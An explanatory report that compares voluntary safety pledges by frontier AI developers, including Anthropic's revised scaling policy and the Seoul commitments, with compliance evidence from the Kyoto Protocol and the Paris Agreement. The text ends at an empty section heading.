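# Why voluntary frontier AI safety pledges are kept or abandoned, judged against evidence from climate treaties

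## What safety pledges and climate treaties have in common

A voluntary safety pledge is a public promise about safety that an AI developer makes without being legally required to. The pledges that matter most come from frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results. Some have also promised to hold a model back if its safeguards aren't good enough.

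The first big AI safety pledges date from 2023, so their record is short. Governments have made promises to each other about greenhouse gases since the 1990s, under the Kyoto Protocol and then the Paris Agreement, which is long enough to see what each government did. A country that cuts its emissions and a company that delays a risky model each bear the cost themselves and share the benefit with everybody else, including rivals that did nothing. This similarity is the main reason to expect the climate record to be informative about AI, although the comparison is closer in some respects than in others.

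### The main pledges, 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They include security testing before release, partly by independent experts, and public reports on what each system can and cannot do. The companies also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has them can run the model. The text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that eight more companies signed in September 2023, that Apple followed in July 2024, and that nobody set up a way to monitor the promises.

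Company safety frameworks came next. These are developers' published policies on how they assess severe risks and what they will do about them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause scaling its models or delay releasing them whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to make them safe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the evaluation group that introduced the idea of such frameworks, counts twelve companies with one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

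The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 turned this practice into something like an industry promise. Sixteen organisations signed, including Zhipu.ai of China, Mistral AI of France and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, and four more joined later. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each signatory to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to name the level of risk it considered intolerable. In the extreme case, a signatory was not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

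The latest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord (some reports list SpaceX in place of xAI). The text is one page long, and the president called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies agreed, among other things, to work with independent auditors (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

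### If-then commitments

Many of the frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place first. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Once a model reaches this tripwire, the developer may release it only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store its weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't yet meet these conditions must wait until it can.

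The developer runs tests to find out how close a model is to the tripwire. Most of these tests, such as exam-style biology questions, are much easier than building a weapon. A model that does badly on the easy tests is probably far from the dangerous ability. A cautious developer also leaves a buffer by acting when the tests suggest the model is near the tripwire.

People can agree on an if-then promise while disagreeing about the danger, which is part of its appeal. Someone who expects dangerous models next year also expects safeguards next year, while someone who thinks such models will never arrive expects to fund little more than testing. But somebody has to decide when the "if" has come true, and this has turned out to be hard. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing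 them doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

### Kyoto and Paris

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, an extension of the 1992 United Nations climate convention, in December 1997, and it took effect in February 2005. It gave industrialised countries binding limits on their greenhouse gas emissions, mostly measured against 1990 levels. Canada's target, for example, was 6% below its 1990 level. Developing countries joined without binding limits, and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. The first round of targets ran to the end of 2012, and the second, which bound fewer countries, ran to the end of 2020.

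Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement, which governments adopted in December 2015. Each country writes its own climate plan and target, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and submits a new one every five years. It also reports on its progress, and experts review the reports. The agreement requires each country to have a target and to report, but sets no penalty for missing the target. This kind of system is usually called pledge and review.

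Company safety frameworks look much more like the Paris Agreement than the Kyoto Protocol. The Seoul signatories chose their own thresholds and wrote their own policies, with no common numerical target set by a treaty or regulator. They may change their approach if they publish the reasons. The Seoul commitments lack the review process that Paris pairs with its pledges. Each company agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check its risks and its adherence to its framework.

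### The collective action problem

A small example with invented numbers shows why such promises are hard to keep. Three developers each have a risky model ready for release. Any developer that delays loses 4 units in sales and competitive position. Each delay also gives all three developers, including the one that delays, a benefit of 2 units each, because a lower chance of disaster is good for all of them.

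A developer that delays alone pays 4 and gets 2 back, so it loses 2. If all three delay, each pays 4 and receives 6, so each gains 2. The full set of results for any one developer looks like this:

| How many of the other two delay | Its result if it delays | Its result if it releases |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 4 |

In every row, the developer gets 2 more by releasing than by delaying. So three developers that each look after their own interest will all release and end up with 0, when they could have had 2 each. This is a collective action problem. A pact between only two of them doesn't help much, because the two that delay still get 0 while the third releases and gets 4. Climate policy has the same structure, with almost two hundred countries deciding whether to burn less coal instead of three developers deciding whether to delay a model.

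Anthropic gave this problem as its reason for rewriting its RSP in February 2026. In the table, a lone delay still does the other two some good. But in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. If that is right, a lone delay could do more harm than good. A company in a race has a commercial interest in believing this, and the policy concedes that the situation has not yet arisen. However, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the head of Google DeepMind, like the head of Anthropic, has suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators stepping in.

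One important limit of the comparison with climate is that some safety work pays for itself. If a safeguard costs 1 instead of 4, a developer gains 1 by adopting it alone, so it needs no pact. Adopting it alone is worthwhile at any cost below 2. Climate policy has similar cases, such as insulation that cuts a fuel bill. Guarding model weights protects a company's most valuable trade secret as well as the public. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said at the signing of the 2026 accord that safety is how companies earn trust, and trust sells products. Anthropic's stricter safeguards against weapons misuse, which it calls ASL-3, also seem to be near the low-cost end. The company says it put them in place on its own "at reasonable costs".

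It doubts that this will last. Its post on the rewrite cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and will probably need government help. The collective action problem is therefore worst for the most demanding promises, above all the promise to stop. A company's record of keeping easy promises is weak evidence that it will keep demanding ones.

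### What counts as success

People who study treaties distinguish several senses in which a pledge can have "worked". Compliance is whether a party did what it promised. Effectiveness is how much the promise changed behaviour compared with what would have happened without it. Depth is how far the promise asks a party to go beyond what it would have done anyway. Participation is how many of the parties that matter have signed up, which in the example above is whether two developers delay or three.

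A pledge can be kept perfectly and still have no effect. Anthropic's first RSP promised a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and tests, for every significant new model. Anthropic had already published one for Claude 2, its leading model at the time, and two months earlier it had promised the White House similar public reports. If Anthropic would have kept publishing model cards anyway, the promise had no effect, however long Anthropic keeps it. Anthropic was open about the overlap, and the same document contained the promise to pause, which had a great deal of depth.

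A pledge can also change a company's behavior even if the company breaks it. A company that has never published a safety report might promise one within a month of each release and then take two months. It has not complied, but the public has reports that it would not otherwise have had.

Compliance is easier to measure than effectiveness, though even that is difficult from outside. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their White House commitments using only what the companies had published, so a low score may mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. Measuring effectiveness requires guessing what would have happened without the pledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they changed anything because of it.

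These measures also conflict with each other. A text that requires little can easily attract many signatures and good compliance, but a demanding one tends to drive away the parties whose signatures matter most. A high compliance rate therefore means little without information about what the text required.

### Five outcomes for a pledge

"Kept or broken" is too coarse for the record that AI developers have built up. Five outcomes cover most of it:

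- Kept. The developer did what it promised, when it promised. By its own account Anthropic did this with its ASL-3 safeguards, which it activated for relevant models in May 2025.
- Kept late. The developer did it after the deadline. A Seoul signatory that published its framework some months after the French summit belongs here.
- Weakened by revision. The developer rewrote the promise so that it asks for less. The 2026 RSP turned a demanding standard for protecting model weights from a requirement on Anthropic into a recommendation for the whole industry.
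- Dropped openly. The developer announced that the promise no longer holds. Anthropic did this with its promise to pause, much as Canada did with its Kyoto target when it withdrew from the protocol.
- Broken silently. The developer stopped doing what it promised, or never started, and told nobody.

Three of these examples come from the same policy. Each promise has its own outcome, because a company can keep one promise in a document while deleting another. Silent breaches are the hardest to count, since they come to light only if someone outside the company looks for them.

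People also disagree about which outcome fits the 2026 rewrite. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard it as a broken commitment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, is milder. It notes that the promise had always been conditional, because a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. It adds that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than that, and that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. "Dropped openly" seems the fairest label for the pause promise, because Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons. Whether the company was right to drop it, and whether people who had relied on it have a grievance, are separate questions.

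Some pledges have no outcome yet. An if-then commitment is untested until its condition is met, however long ago it was made. The auditing promise in the 2026 accord is also pending, because according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the signatories have until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

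## How Kyoto's binding targets worked and who met them

Many AI safety pledges are still too recent to judge, but the accounts for the first round of Kyoto targets, which covered emissions from 2008 to 2012, closed years ago. The secretariat of the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC) published most countries' final figures in August 2016 and Ukraine's a year later (UNFCCC, *Final Compilation and Accounting Report for the first commitment period*, 2016). On paper, every country that stayed in the treaty met its target, but it is much less clear how many of them emitted less because of the treaty.

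### From a target to an allowance

Each country's target was a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The target set a single allowance for the five years combined, so one cold winter would not put a country in breach. Countries received their allowances as tradable units, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. After the five years, a country had to hand in one unit for every tonne it had emitted.

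A country that emitted more than its allowance could still comply by getting hold of extra units. Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, describe the main ways to do this:

- Buy allowances from another country that has a target. The total number of units stays the same.
- Pay for a project that cuts emissions in another country that has a target. The host gives up one of its own allowances for each credit, so the total stays the same here too.
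- Pay for a project in a developing country, which has no target. This creates new credits and so raises the total that industrialised countries may emit. It is harmless to the climate only if the project would not have gone ahead without the money.
- Claim units for carbon that the country's own forests and farmland absorbed.

The fifteen countries then in the European Union also pooled their targets. If the group as a whole had enough units, each member counted as compliant.

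Free trading tempted countries to sell units early, which could leave them with too few to meet their targets. The UNFCCC trading rules therefore required each country to keep a reserve of 90% of its allowance or five times its latest yearly emissions, whichever was lower.

Here is the arithmetic for an imaginary country that has to cut its emissions by 8% and doesn't quite manage it.

| Step | Million tonnes |
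|---|---|
| Emissions in the base year | 100 |
| Average yearly limit, 8% lower | 92 |
| Allowance for five years (5 × 92) | 460 |
| Actual emissions over the five years | 480 |
| Credits bought abroad | 12 |
| Shortfall (480 − 460 − 12) | 8 |
| Deduction from the next allowance (8 × 1.3) | 10.4 |

The country emitted 20 million tonnes more than its target allowed, but its shortfall was only 8 million because it bought credits for the other 12 million. Another 8 million credits would have brought it into full compliance, since compliance did not depend on whether a country cut its own emissions or paid others to cut theirs.

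### Review and the Enforcement Branch

Expert teams reviewed each country's emissions figures and unit accounts, and referred any problems the country had not resolved to Kyoto's Compliance Committee. A government could also refer another country if it supplied evidence. The committee's Facilitative Branch gave advice and arranged help, and its Enforcement Branch ruled on breaches.

The Enforcement Branch had ten members, all with legal experience, who served as individuals rather than as government delegates. According to the UNFCCC rules on compliance, which governments adopted in December 2005, a contested decision needed three quarters of the votes and separate majorities among the members from industrialised and developing countries. An accused country had ten weeks to reply, could ask for a public hearing, and had another ten weeks to answer a preliminary finding. A country found to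 have missed its target could appeal to the full conference of governments, but only by arguing that the process had been unfair.

A country that had missed its target could still avoid a penalty by buying the emission units it lacked. It had until 100 days after the deadline for the final expert review to do so. For the first round, this extra time ran out on 18 November 2015, almost three years after the emissions period had ended.

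A country whose emissions still exceeded its allowance lost 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for each excess tonne, had to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and could no longer sell allowances.

### Why the penalty was weak

The deduction works like a loan with interest. The country in the table emits 8 million tonnes over its target and loses 10.4 million tonnes from its allowance for the next period. If the deduction comes five years later, the interest is about 5.4% a year. Countries that missed their targets faced no fine or trade sanction.

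Worse, the repayment was due from an allowance that had not yet been set. Governments agreed on the second round of targets only in December 2012, in the last weeks of the first round, and each country had a say in its own target. Suppose the country in the table would otherwise have accepted another 8% cut. If it holds out for a 5.92% cut instead, its new allowance is 470.4 million tonnes. After the penalty is subtracted, it has 460 million, the same as it would have had without a penalty, though the negotiations may have been awkward.

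A country could also refuse to take a second target. Japan did so, although its emissions had exceeded its first allowance and it had needed to buy foreign units to comply. If it had bought too few, there would have been no second allowance to deduct from. The amendment setting new targets for the countries that accepted them gained legal force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the second round. Canada avoided a deduction by withdrawing from the treaty before the first accounts closed.

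It is also doubtful whether a country would have been legally obliged to accept the deduction. Under the protocol, a compliance procedure with binding consequences requires an amendment. Governments adopted the procedure by an ordinary decision and postponed the amendment, which they never adopted.

The trading ban was a better penalty in that it took effect at once. Ukraine, which had a large surplus to sell, lost the right to trade in 2011 over irregularities in its emissions reporting. It submitted a plan and updated reports over the following winter, and the Enforcement Branch restored its trading rights on 9 March 2012, according to Climate Case Chart. Ukraine had good reason to fix its reporting quickly, but one case isn't enough to show that the ban caused the fix.

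Ukraine was also the only country to come close to the 1.3 deduction. It had emitted about 2 billion tonnes over the five years and held about 4 billion allowances, according to Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol* (2015). It needed to hand in only half of them but had handed in none by the deadline. Its registry had lost its connection to the UN's transaction log in August 2015, which the government blamed on technical, organisational and financial problems.

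Taken literally, this was a shortfall of 2 billion tonnes and called for a deduction of 2.6 billion. In UNFCCC's *Preliminary finding* (2016), the Enforcement Branch ruled that Ukraine had broken the reporting rules, but that the evidence did not let it determine whether Ukraine had missed its target, since the country had apparently held enough units all along. Ukraine then repaired its registry and resubmitted its report, and UNFCCC's *Decision on resolution of the question of implementation* (2017) closed the case that September. The branch never applied the deduction to any party for the first round.

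### Who met their targets

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) gives the fullest count of which countries met their targets. It compares each country's allowance with the final data on national emissions for 2008–2012 and the final records of unit transfers. Of the 36 countries that took part to the end, 27 kept their domestic emissions within their allowance. The other nine emitted more than theirs but complied by acquiring units from elsewhere.

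The nine were Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was only about 1% of the yearly emissions that Kyoto capped, according to *Final Kyoto analysis shows 100% compliance* (2016), a press release from the journal's publisher. Iceland complied with the help of an exemption for small countries with large new industrial plants, which let it exclude about 14% of its emissions.

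The group as a whole beat its target by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes a year, mostly for reasons that had little to do with climate policy. When the Soviet bloc collapsed, so did much of its heavy industry, and its emissions fell steeply in the early 1990s. Negotiators in 1997 still measured these countries' targets against the base year, which came before the fall. Carbon Market Watch (2013), a campaign group, points out that many of the countries were already well below their targets when they accepted them. These targets, like Anthropic's early promise of model cards, required nothing new. Critics call the resulting surplus "hot air". Point Carbon (2012), a market analysis firm, estimated Russia's surplus at 5.9 billion tonnes over the five years, Ukraine's at 2.6 billion and Poland's at 0.75 billion.

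Morel and Shishlov measured hot air as the fall in emissions in the former Eastern Bloc between the base year and 1997, which came to 2.2 billion tonnes a year. The 36 countries had a combined target of 4% below base-year emissions, but with the hot air taken out it would have been 22.5% below. They ended up about 24% below, so even the tougher target would have been within reach. But on the preliminary data then available, the group would have fallen just short if both the hot air and the rules that gave credit for forests and land use had been removed.

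Governments had not finished writing those land rules when they agreed the targets in 1997. In Morel and Shishlov's data, the rules moved Australia, Italy, New Zealand and Slovenia from above their allowances to within them. Australia gained the most because a clause on land clearing raised its baseline by almost a third.

### What Kyoto caused

Counting allowances cannot show what countries would have emitted without the treaty. Grubb, the editor of the journal that published the compliance study, notes that emissions in the EU and Japan in 2008–2012 were at least 20% below the central projections made after the 1997 agreement. But those projections did not anticipate the financial crisis. Morel and Shishlov estimate that developed countries' yearly emissions fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009, and anyone who measures Kyoto's effect against the old projections credits the treaty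 with that fall too.

*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011), a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2012, used data on 40 countries to compare those with Kyoto targets to those without. Between 1997–2000 and 2004–2007, average carbon dioxide emissions per person rose by about 20% in the countries without targets and by about 4% in those with them.

That gap could be misleading, because governments that expected their emissions to fall anyway had less reason to refuse a target. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore needed something that made a country more likely to accept Kyoto but did not itself affect emissions. They chose membership of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and genocide. Countries that joined the court were also more inclined to take on Kyoto commitments, and joining should not change a country's emissions.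 The study also used past population growth. This method, known as instrumental variables, uses only the differences in Kyoto membership that these two factors can predict.

Kyoto's targets are estimated to have cut domestic emissions by about 7%. But the countries' carbon footprints, which count the emissions from making everything their residents buy, did not fall. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 17 percentage points. If a steel mill in a Kyoto country closes and its customers buy Chinese steel instead, the emissions move to China but still count toward the Kyoto country's footprint. Economists call this carbon leakage, and on these estimates it offset the entire domestic cut.

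The 7% estimate is less solid than it looks. Leaving China out of the comparison lowers it to 5.4% and makes it statistically weaker. Governments that favor international courts may also favor green policies for reasons unrelated to Kyoto, although the analysis controls for EU membership and other environmental treaties. The data also end in 2007, a year before the first target period began, so the study measures only what countries did between ratifying and the start of that period.

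Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, were more pessimistic. They used the synthetic control method, which compares each country that had a target with a weighted mix of places that didn't, including US states. The weights are chosen so that the mix's emissions closely track the country's before the treaty. If both start at 100, and the mix later rises to 110 while the country rises to 104, the estimated effect is a cut of 6. The researcher repeats the exercise on places that had no target, to see how often a gap that large appears by chance.

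Almer and Winkler found very little evidence of any cut by the major emitters. An earlier version of their paper, *The Effect of Kyoto Emission Targets on Domestic CO2 Emissions* (2012), examined seven countries and could rule out "no effect" only for Great Britain.

In *The Kyoto protocol*, Maamoun (2019) applied a later version of the method and called the treaty "a hidden success". This version estimates the shocks that all countries share, such as a recession or a jump in oil prices, and how strongly each country responds to them. It then predicts what the industrialised countries would have emitted without Kyoto. Their actual emissions were about 7% lower than predicted, according to Maamoun's interview in Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*. Maamoun concedes there that the targets may not have been ambitious enough.

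These results conflict less than they seem to. An average cut of 7% across many countries can be clearly distinguished from noise even when a 7% cut in a single country cannot. So Almer and Winkler's failure to find an effect country by country is compatible with a modest average effect, though it is evidence against a large one.

Other differences come from choices that every such study has to make. UNFCCC records show what each country emitted, but not when the treaty began to affect emissions. Governments adopted it in 1997, most of those with targets ratified it in 2002, it took effect in 2005, and the targets applied from 2008. If countries started cutting emissions during a study's "before" period, the study will miss part of the effect. Isaksen (2018) raises this problem of anticipation for older air pollution treaties, along with two others that also apply to Kyoto. Countries join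 for reasons connected to where their emissions were already heading, and a treaty can change emissions in the comparison countries.

Leakage makes the last problem serious. If a factory that emits 4 million tonnes moves from a country with a target to one without, emissions fall by 4 million tonnes in the first country and rise by 4 million in the second. A researcher who subtracts one change from the other finds an effect of 8 million tonnes, even though total emissions have not changed. Both 7% estimates rely on comparisons with countries without targets, so they may be too high even as measures of domestic cuts.

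The evidence is better for one channel, the carbon market that the EU set up in 2005, which obliged power stations and factories to hold permits for their emissions. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that the market cut CO2 emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8%, between 2008 and 2016. That is almost half of what EU governments had promised under Kyoto, though the estimate includes four years after the first round ended. The pressure on companies came from European law, and no one knows whether the EU would have passed that law without Kyoto.

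Taken together, the studies suggest that Kyoto likely cut domestic emissions slightly on average, probably by no more than several percent. The evidence that it lowered global emissions is much weaker.

### Did countries comply because they meant to, or because it was easy?

High compliance with treaties is common, and scholars were debating why before Kyoto existed. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign. Governments negotiate terms that suit their interests, feel bound by their word, and save effort by following a settled rule instead of reconsidering it each time. When they fail to comply, the usual causes are vague wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, and the time it takes to change an economy. Punishment doesn't fix any of these, so Chayes and Chayes prefer clearer rules, open reporting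 and practical help.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accept in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance with treaties is high. They argue that this is because most treaties require little that governments would not have done anyway. If they are right, the good record of treaties without strong penalties doesn't show whether a demanding treaty could do without them. They expect more demanding treaties to need stronger enforcement, because the reward for cheating is larger.

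Kyoto's Compliance Committee had a branch for each view, one to help countries comply and one to punish those that didn't, but the two views predict different results. If Chayes and Chayes are right, failures should be rare and mostly due to confusion or incapacity, and countries should spend money to comply even when nobody can effectively punish them. If Downs and colleagues are right, compliance should be easiest where the target required least, and countries whose targets required the most should fail or leave.

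Ukraine fits the first account almost perfectly. It had twice the units it needed but failed to hand them in because its registry had broken down. Deducting 2.6 billion tonnes would have been absurd, and a plan to repair the registry solved the problem.

Japan bought foreign units throughout the first round and met its target, although the penalty for missing it was weak and became almost meaningless once Japan had declined a second target. Fear of the Enforcement Branch is therefore a poor explanation for Japan's compliance. Something else must have moved the government, perhaps concern for its reputation or a sense of obligation. But keeping the promise was also cheap. According to the publisher's press release, Kyoto and related climate policies cost the EU up to 0.1% of national income, and Japan less than that. Japan's purchases show that a government will pay a little to keep its word,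 but not that it would pay a lot.

The overall pattern supports Downs and colleagues. Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours had the largest surpluses and needed to do the least. The United States and Canada both ended up above the targets they had negotiated, but the United States never ratified the treaty and Canada had left it by the time the accounts closed. According to Morel and Shishlov, the 38 countries that accepted targets in 1997 produced 39% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2010, and the 36 that stayed produced 24%. The perfect compliance record therefore leaves out nearly two fifths of the emissions that the original targets would have covered. A spotless record among a group of AI developers would be similarly incomplete if the developers that found the promise burdensome had already left the group.

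Full participation alone would not have made Kyoto demanding. Shishlov and colleagues calculate that with the United States and Canada included, the group would still have beaten its combined target by about 1.4 billion tonnes a year. Countries short of units could have bought them from Russia and Ukraine, as negotiators in 1997 expected the United States to do. The group would have missed its target only if the hot air had been removed as well, by about 1.2 billion tonnes a year on Morel and Shishlov's preliminary figures.

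But Kyoto's record doesn't settle the other half of the argument, about what a demanding treaty needs. Most of the countries that stayed had shallow targets, and a determined government could negotiate away the main penalty. No country with a deep target ever faced a penalty it could not escape, so Kyoto did not directly test whether strong enforcement would have kept such a country in compliance or led it to withdraw sooner.

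## How countries have performed under the Paris Agreement

The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets, and the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. The 2015 Paris Agreement instead requires countries to set a target and report on it, but not to reach it. Nearly every country is still a member. However, most of the large emitters with demanding targets for 2030 are behind schedule, and the world would miss the agreement's temperature goal even if every country hit its target.

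### What is binding and what is not

Every member has to submit and renew a target (its NDC), report on progress, and take domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" that target. Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, calls the duties on emissions "binding obligations of conduct", meaning that a government must make an effort but doesn't have to succeed. A government that took no measures could be in breach of the agreement, according to the French think tank IDDRI, but one whose measures were too weak would not be.

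Each country's new target is supposed to go further than its last and reflect its "highest possible ambition", but nobody can reject a weak one. Tol's *The structure of the climate debate* (2016) describes the arrangement as a switch to pledge and review after 20 years of failed attempts to negotiate binding targets.

The political scientist David Victor explains the case for switching to non-binding targets in Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate goals*. If missing a target breaks international law, diplomats may weaken the target until they are sure of meeting it, or their country may refuse to join or withdraw later. All three happened under Kyoto. A government can set a more ambitious target, one it isn't sure it can meet, if the target is non-binding. American politics also favored non-binding targets, because a treaty with new binding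 ones would probably have needed approval from the Senate, which was unlikely to give it.

A committee of twelve experts oversees compliance, with much narrower powers than Kyoto's Enforcement Branch had. It can open a case on its own initiative when a country hasn't submitted an NDC or a required report. If a submitted report has serious and persistent flaws, the committee needs the country's consent to look into them. It can talk to the government, help it find money or expertise, recommend a plan, and state publicly that a required document is missing. It can't impose penalties, since the agreement says it must be "non-punitive", and it can't rule on whether a target is too weak or whether a country met it.

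The committee may also study problems that many countries share, but it may not use such a study to examine one country's compliance, according to a rule quoted on the oil company Shell's climate blog. A country that has filed its paperwork can therefore miss its target by any margin without hearing from the committee.

### Progress towards the 2030 targets

The first progress reports under the agreement allow a rough count of which countries are on course to meet their targets. *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time*, published in June 2026 by the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, covers 14 members of the G20 group of large economies. It compares each member's recent emissions trend with the trend needed to reach its 2030 target. Australia, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Turkey are on course. The other nine, including the United States,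 the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Brazil, need to improve on their recent trend. The first five produce about 9% of global emissions and the other nine about 30%.

Four of the five (Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Turkey) were already emitting less in 2022 than their 2030 targets allow, so they only have to limit growth. Australia has to keep cutting. Indonesia and Turkey could let their emissions grow by almost 4% a year until 2030 (more than a third in total) and still meet their targets. Russia's target is to stay below 70% of its 1990 emissions, so the Soviet collapse is helping it to comply for a second time.

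Most of the nine need to cut emissions much faster to meet their targets. Canada's emissions had been falling by 1.3% a year, but they need to fall by 5.5% a year from 2022 onwards. At the old pace, its emissions in 2030 would be about 10% below their 2022 level, while its target calls for about 36%. The United Kingdom has to speed up its cuts from 3.2% a year to 5.4%, and the EU, Japan and Mexico have to double their pace. Argentina needs to cut emissions by only 1% a year, but its emissions have been rising.

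These figures have an important weakness because the emissions data stop at 2022, and for most countries the trend covers only 2018 to 2022, which includes the pandemic. The trend also can't reflect policies adopted later, or later repeals such as those in the United States before it left the agreement in January 2026. Governments have little reason to exaggerate their own failures, but their projections are not much more optimistic. Seven of the G20 members that published a projection for 2030 expect that they may miss their targets, and the United Kingdom, South Korea and Canada project emissions at least 25% above theirs. If the reports keep to their present timetable, actual emissions figures for 2030 will be published at the end of 2032.

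The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) uses a different method, comparing each target with the emissions expected under existing policies. GreentechLead's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* puts UNEP's 2025 count at seven G20 members likely to meet their 2030 targets and nine off track or uncertain. UNEP also found that some members' targets were weaker than what their existing policies would achieve.

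WRI left out China, India and Saudi Arabia because their targets don't set a level of emissions for 2030. China promised 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030 and had 1,600 by 2024. It also promised to cut its carbon intensity, the carbon it emits per unit of economic output, by 65% from the 2005 level, and had cut it by 51% by 2021. India promised a 45% cut on the same measure and had achieved 37% by 2022. Emissions can still rise under such a target, by 10% if a country's economy doubles while its intensity falls by 45%. Saudi Arabia published too little for anyone to assess its progress.

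Even for a single country, measured compliance can depend heavily on how compliance is defined. *Measuring compliance* (Kornek, 2026) uses AI text analysis to compare countries' targets with their national laws and policies, and scores each country from 0 to 1. In the preliminary results, China scores 0.33 on a strict definition of compliance and 0.84 on a broad one. On cutting emissions alone, it scores 0.22 on the strict definition and 0.64 on the broad one.

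### How far all the pledges fall short

The Paris goal is to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. Every year UNEP compares countries' pledges with the cuts needed to meet this goal. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports the main finding of the October 2026 edition, that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C, at least temporarily. On the best path still open, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of UNEP's summary, also gives the cuts needed just to stay below 2°C. All cuts below are relative to 2025 emissions.

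| Year | Cut if countries carry out their pledges | Cut needed to stay below 2°C | Cut needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5–8% | 11% | 18% |
| 2035 | 11–15% | 24% | 45% |

Countries' pledges would deliver at most a third of the emissions cuts needed by 2035 to limit warming to 1.5°C, and roughly half to two thirds of those needed for 2°C. Annual emissions in 2035 would still be 16 billion tonnes above the level consistent with 1.5°C and 6 billion tonnes above the level for 2°C. Both tonnage figures assume that countries also carry out their conditional pledges, many of which depend on foreign aid.

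The gap of 16 billion tonnes would be 25 billion if UNEP still measured pledges against the path in its 2025 report, on which emissions started falling in 2020 and warming barely passed 1.5°C. UNEP dropped that path because it is no longer achievable, and the new one allows more warming. The gap can therefore shrink from one report to the next even when countries fail to cut emissions, because that failure can lead UNEP to adopt an easier goal.

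Most of the shortfall comes from pledges that were too small rather than from broken ones. UNEP expects warming of 2.8°C this century under current policies. If countries keep their pledges, it expects 2.6°C, as reported in Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from Climate Action Tracker, a group that rates governments' climate policies, puts the figures at 2.7°C and 2.6°C. On these estimates, full compliance with the 2030 and 2035 targets would avoid only 0.1–0.2°C of warming, and warming would still exceed 1.5°C by more than a degree.

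The missed targets still matter despite the small difference. WRI cites UNEP's estimate that emissions under current policies exceed those under the pledges by a little less than the United States emits in a year. Climate Action Tracker assumes that a country whose target is weaker than its policies will follow its policies. Without that assumption, the pledges would look even less useful. Climate Action Tracker's projection falls to 1.9°C if governments also meet every long-term promise, including net-zero promises, but most of those deadlines are decades away.

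### Do bold pledges mean anything?

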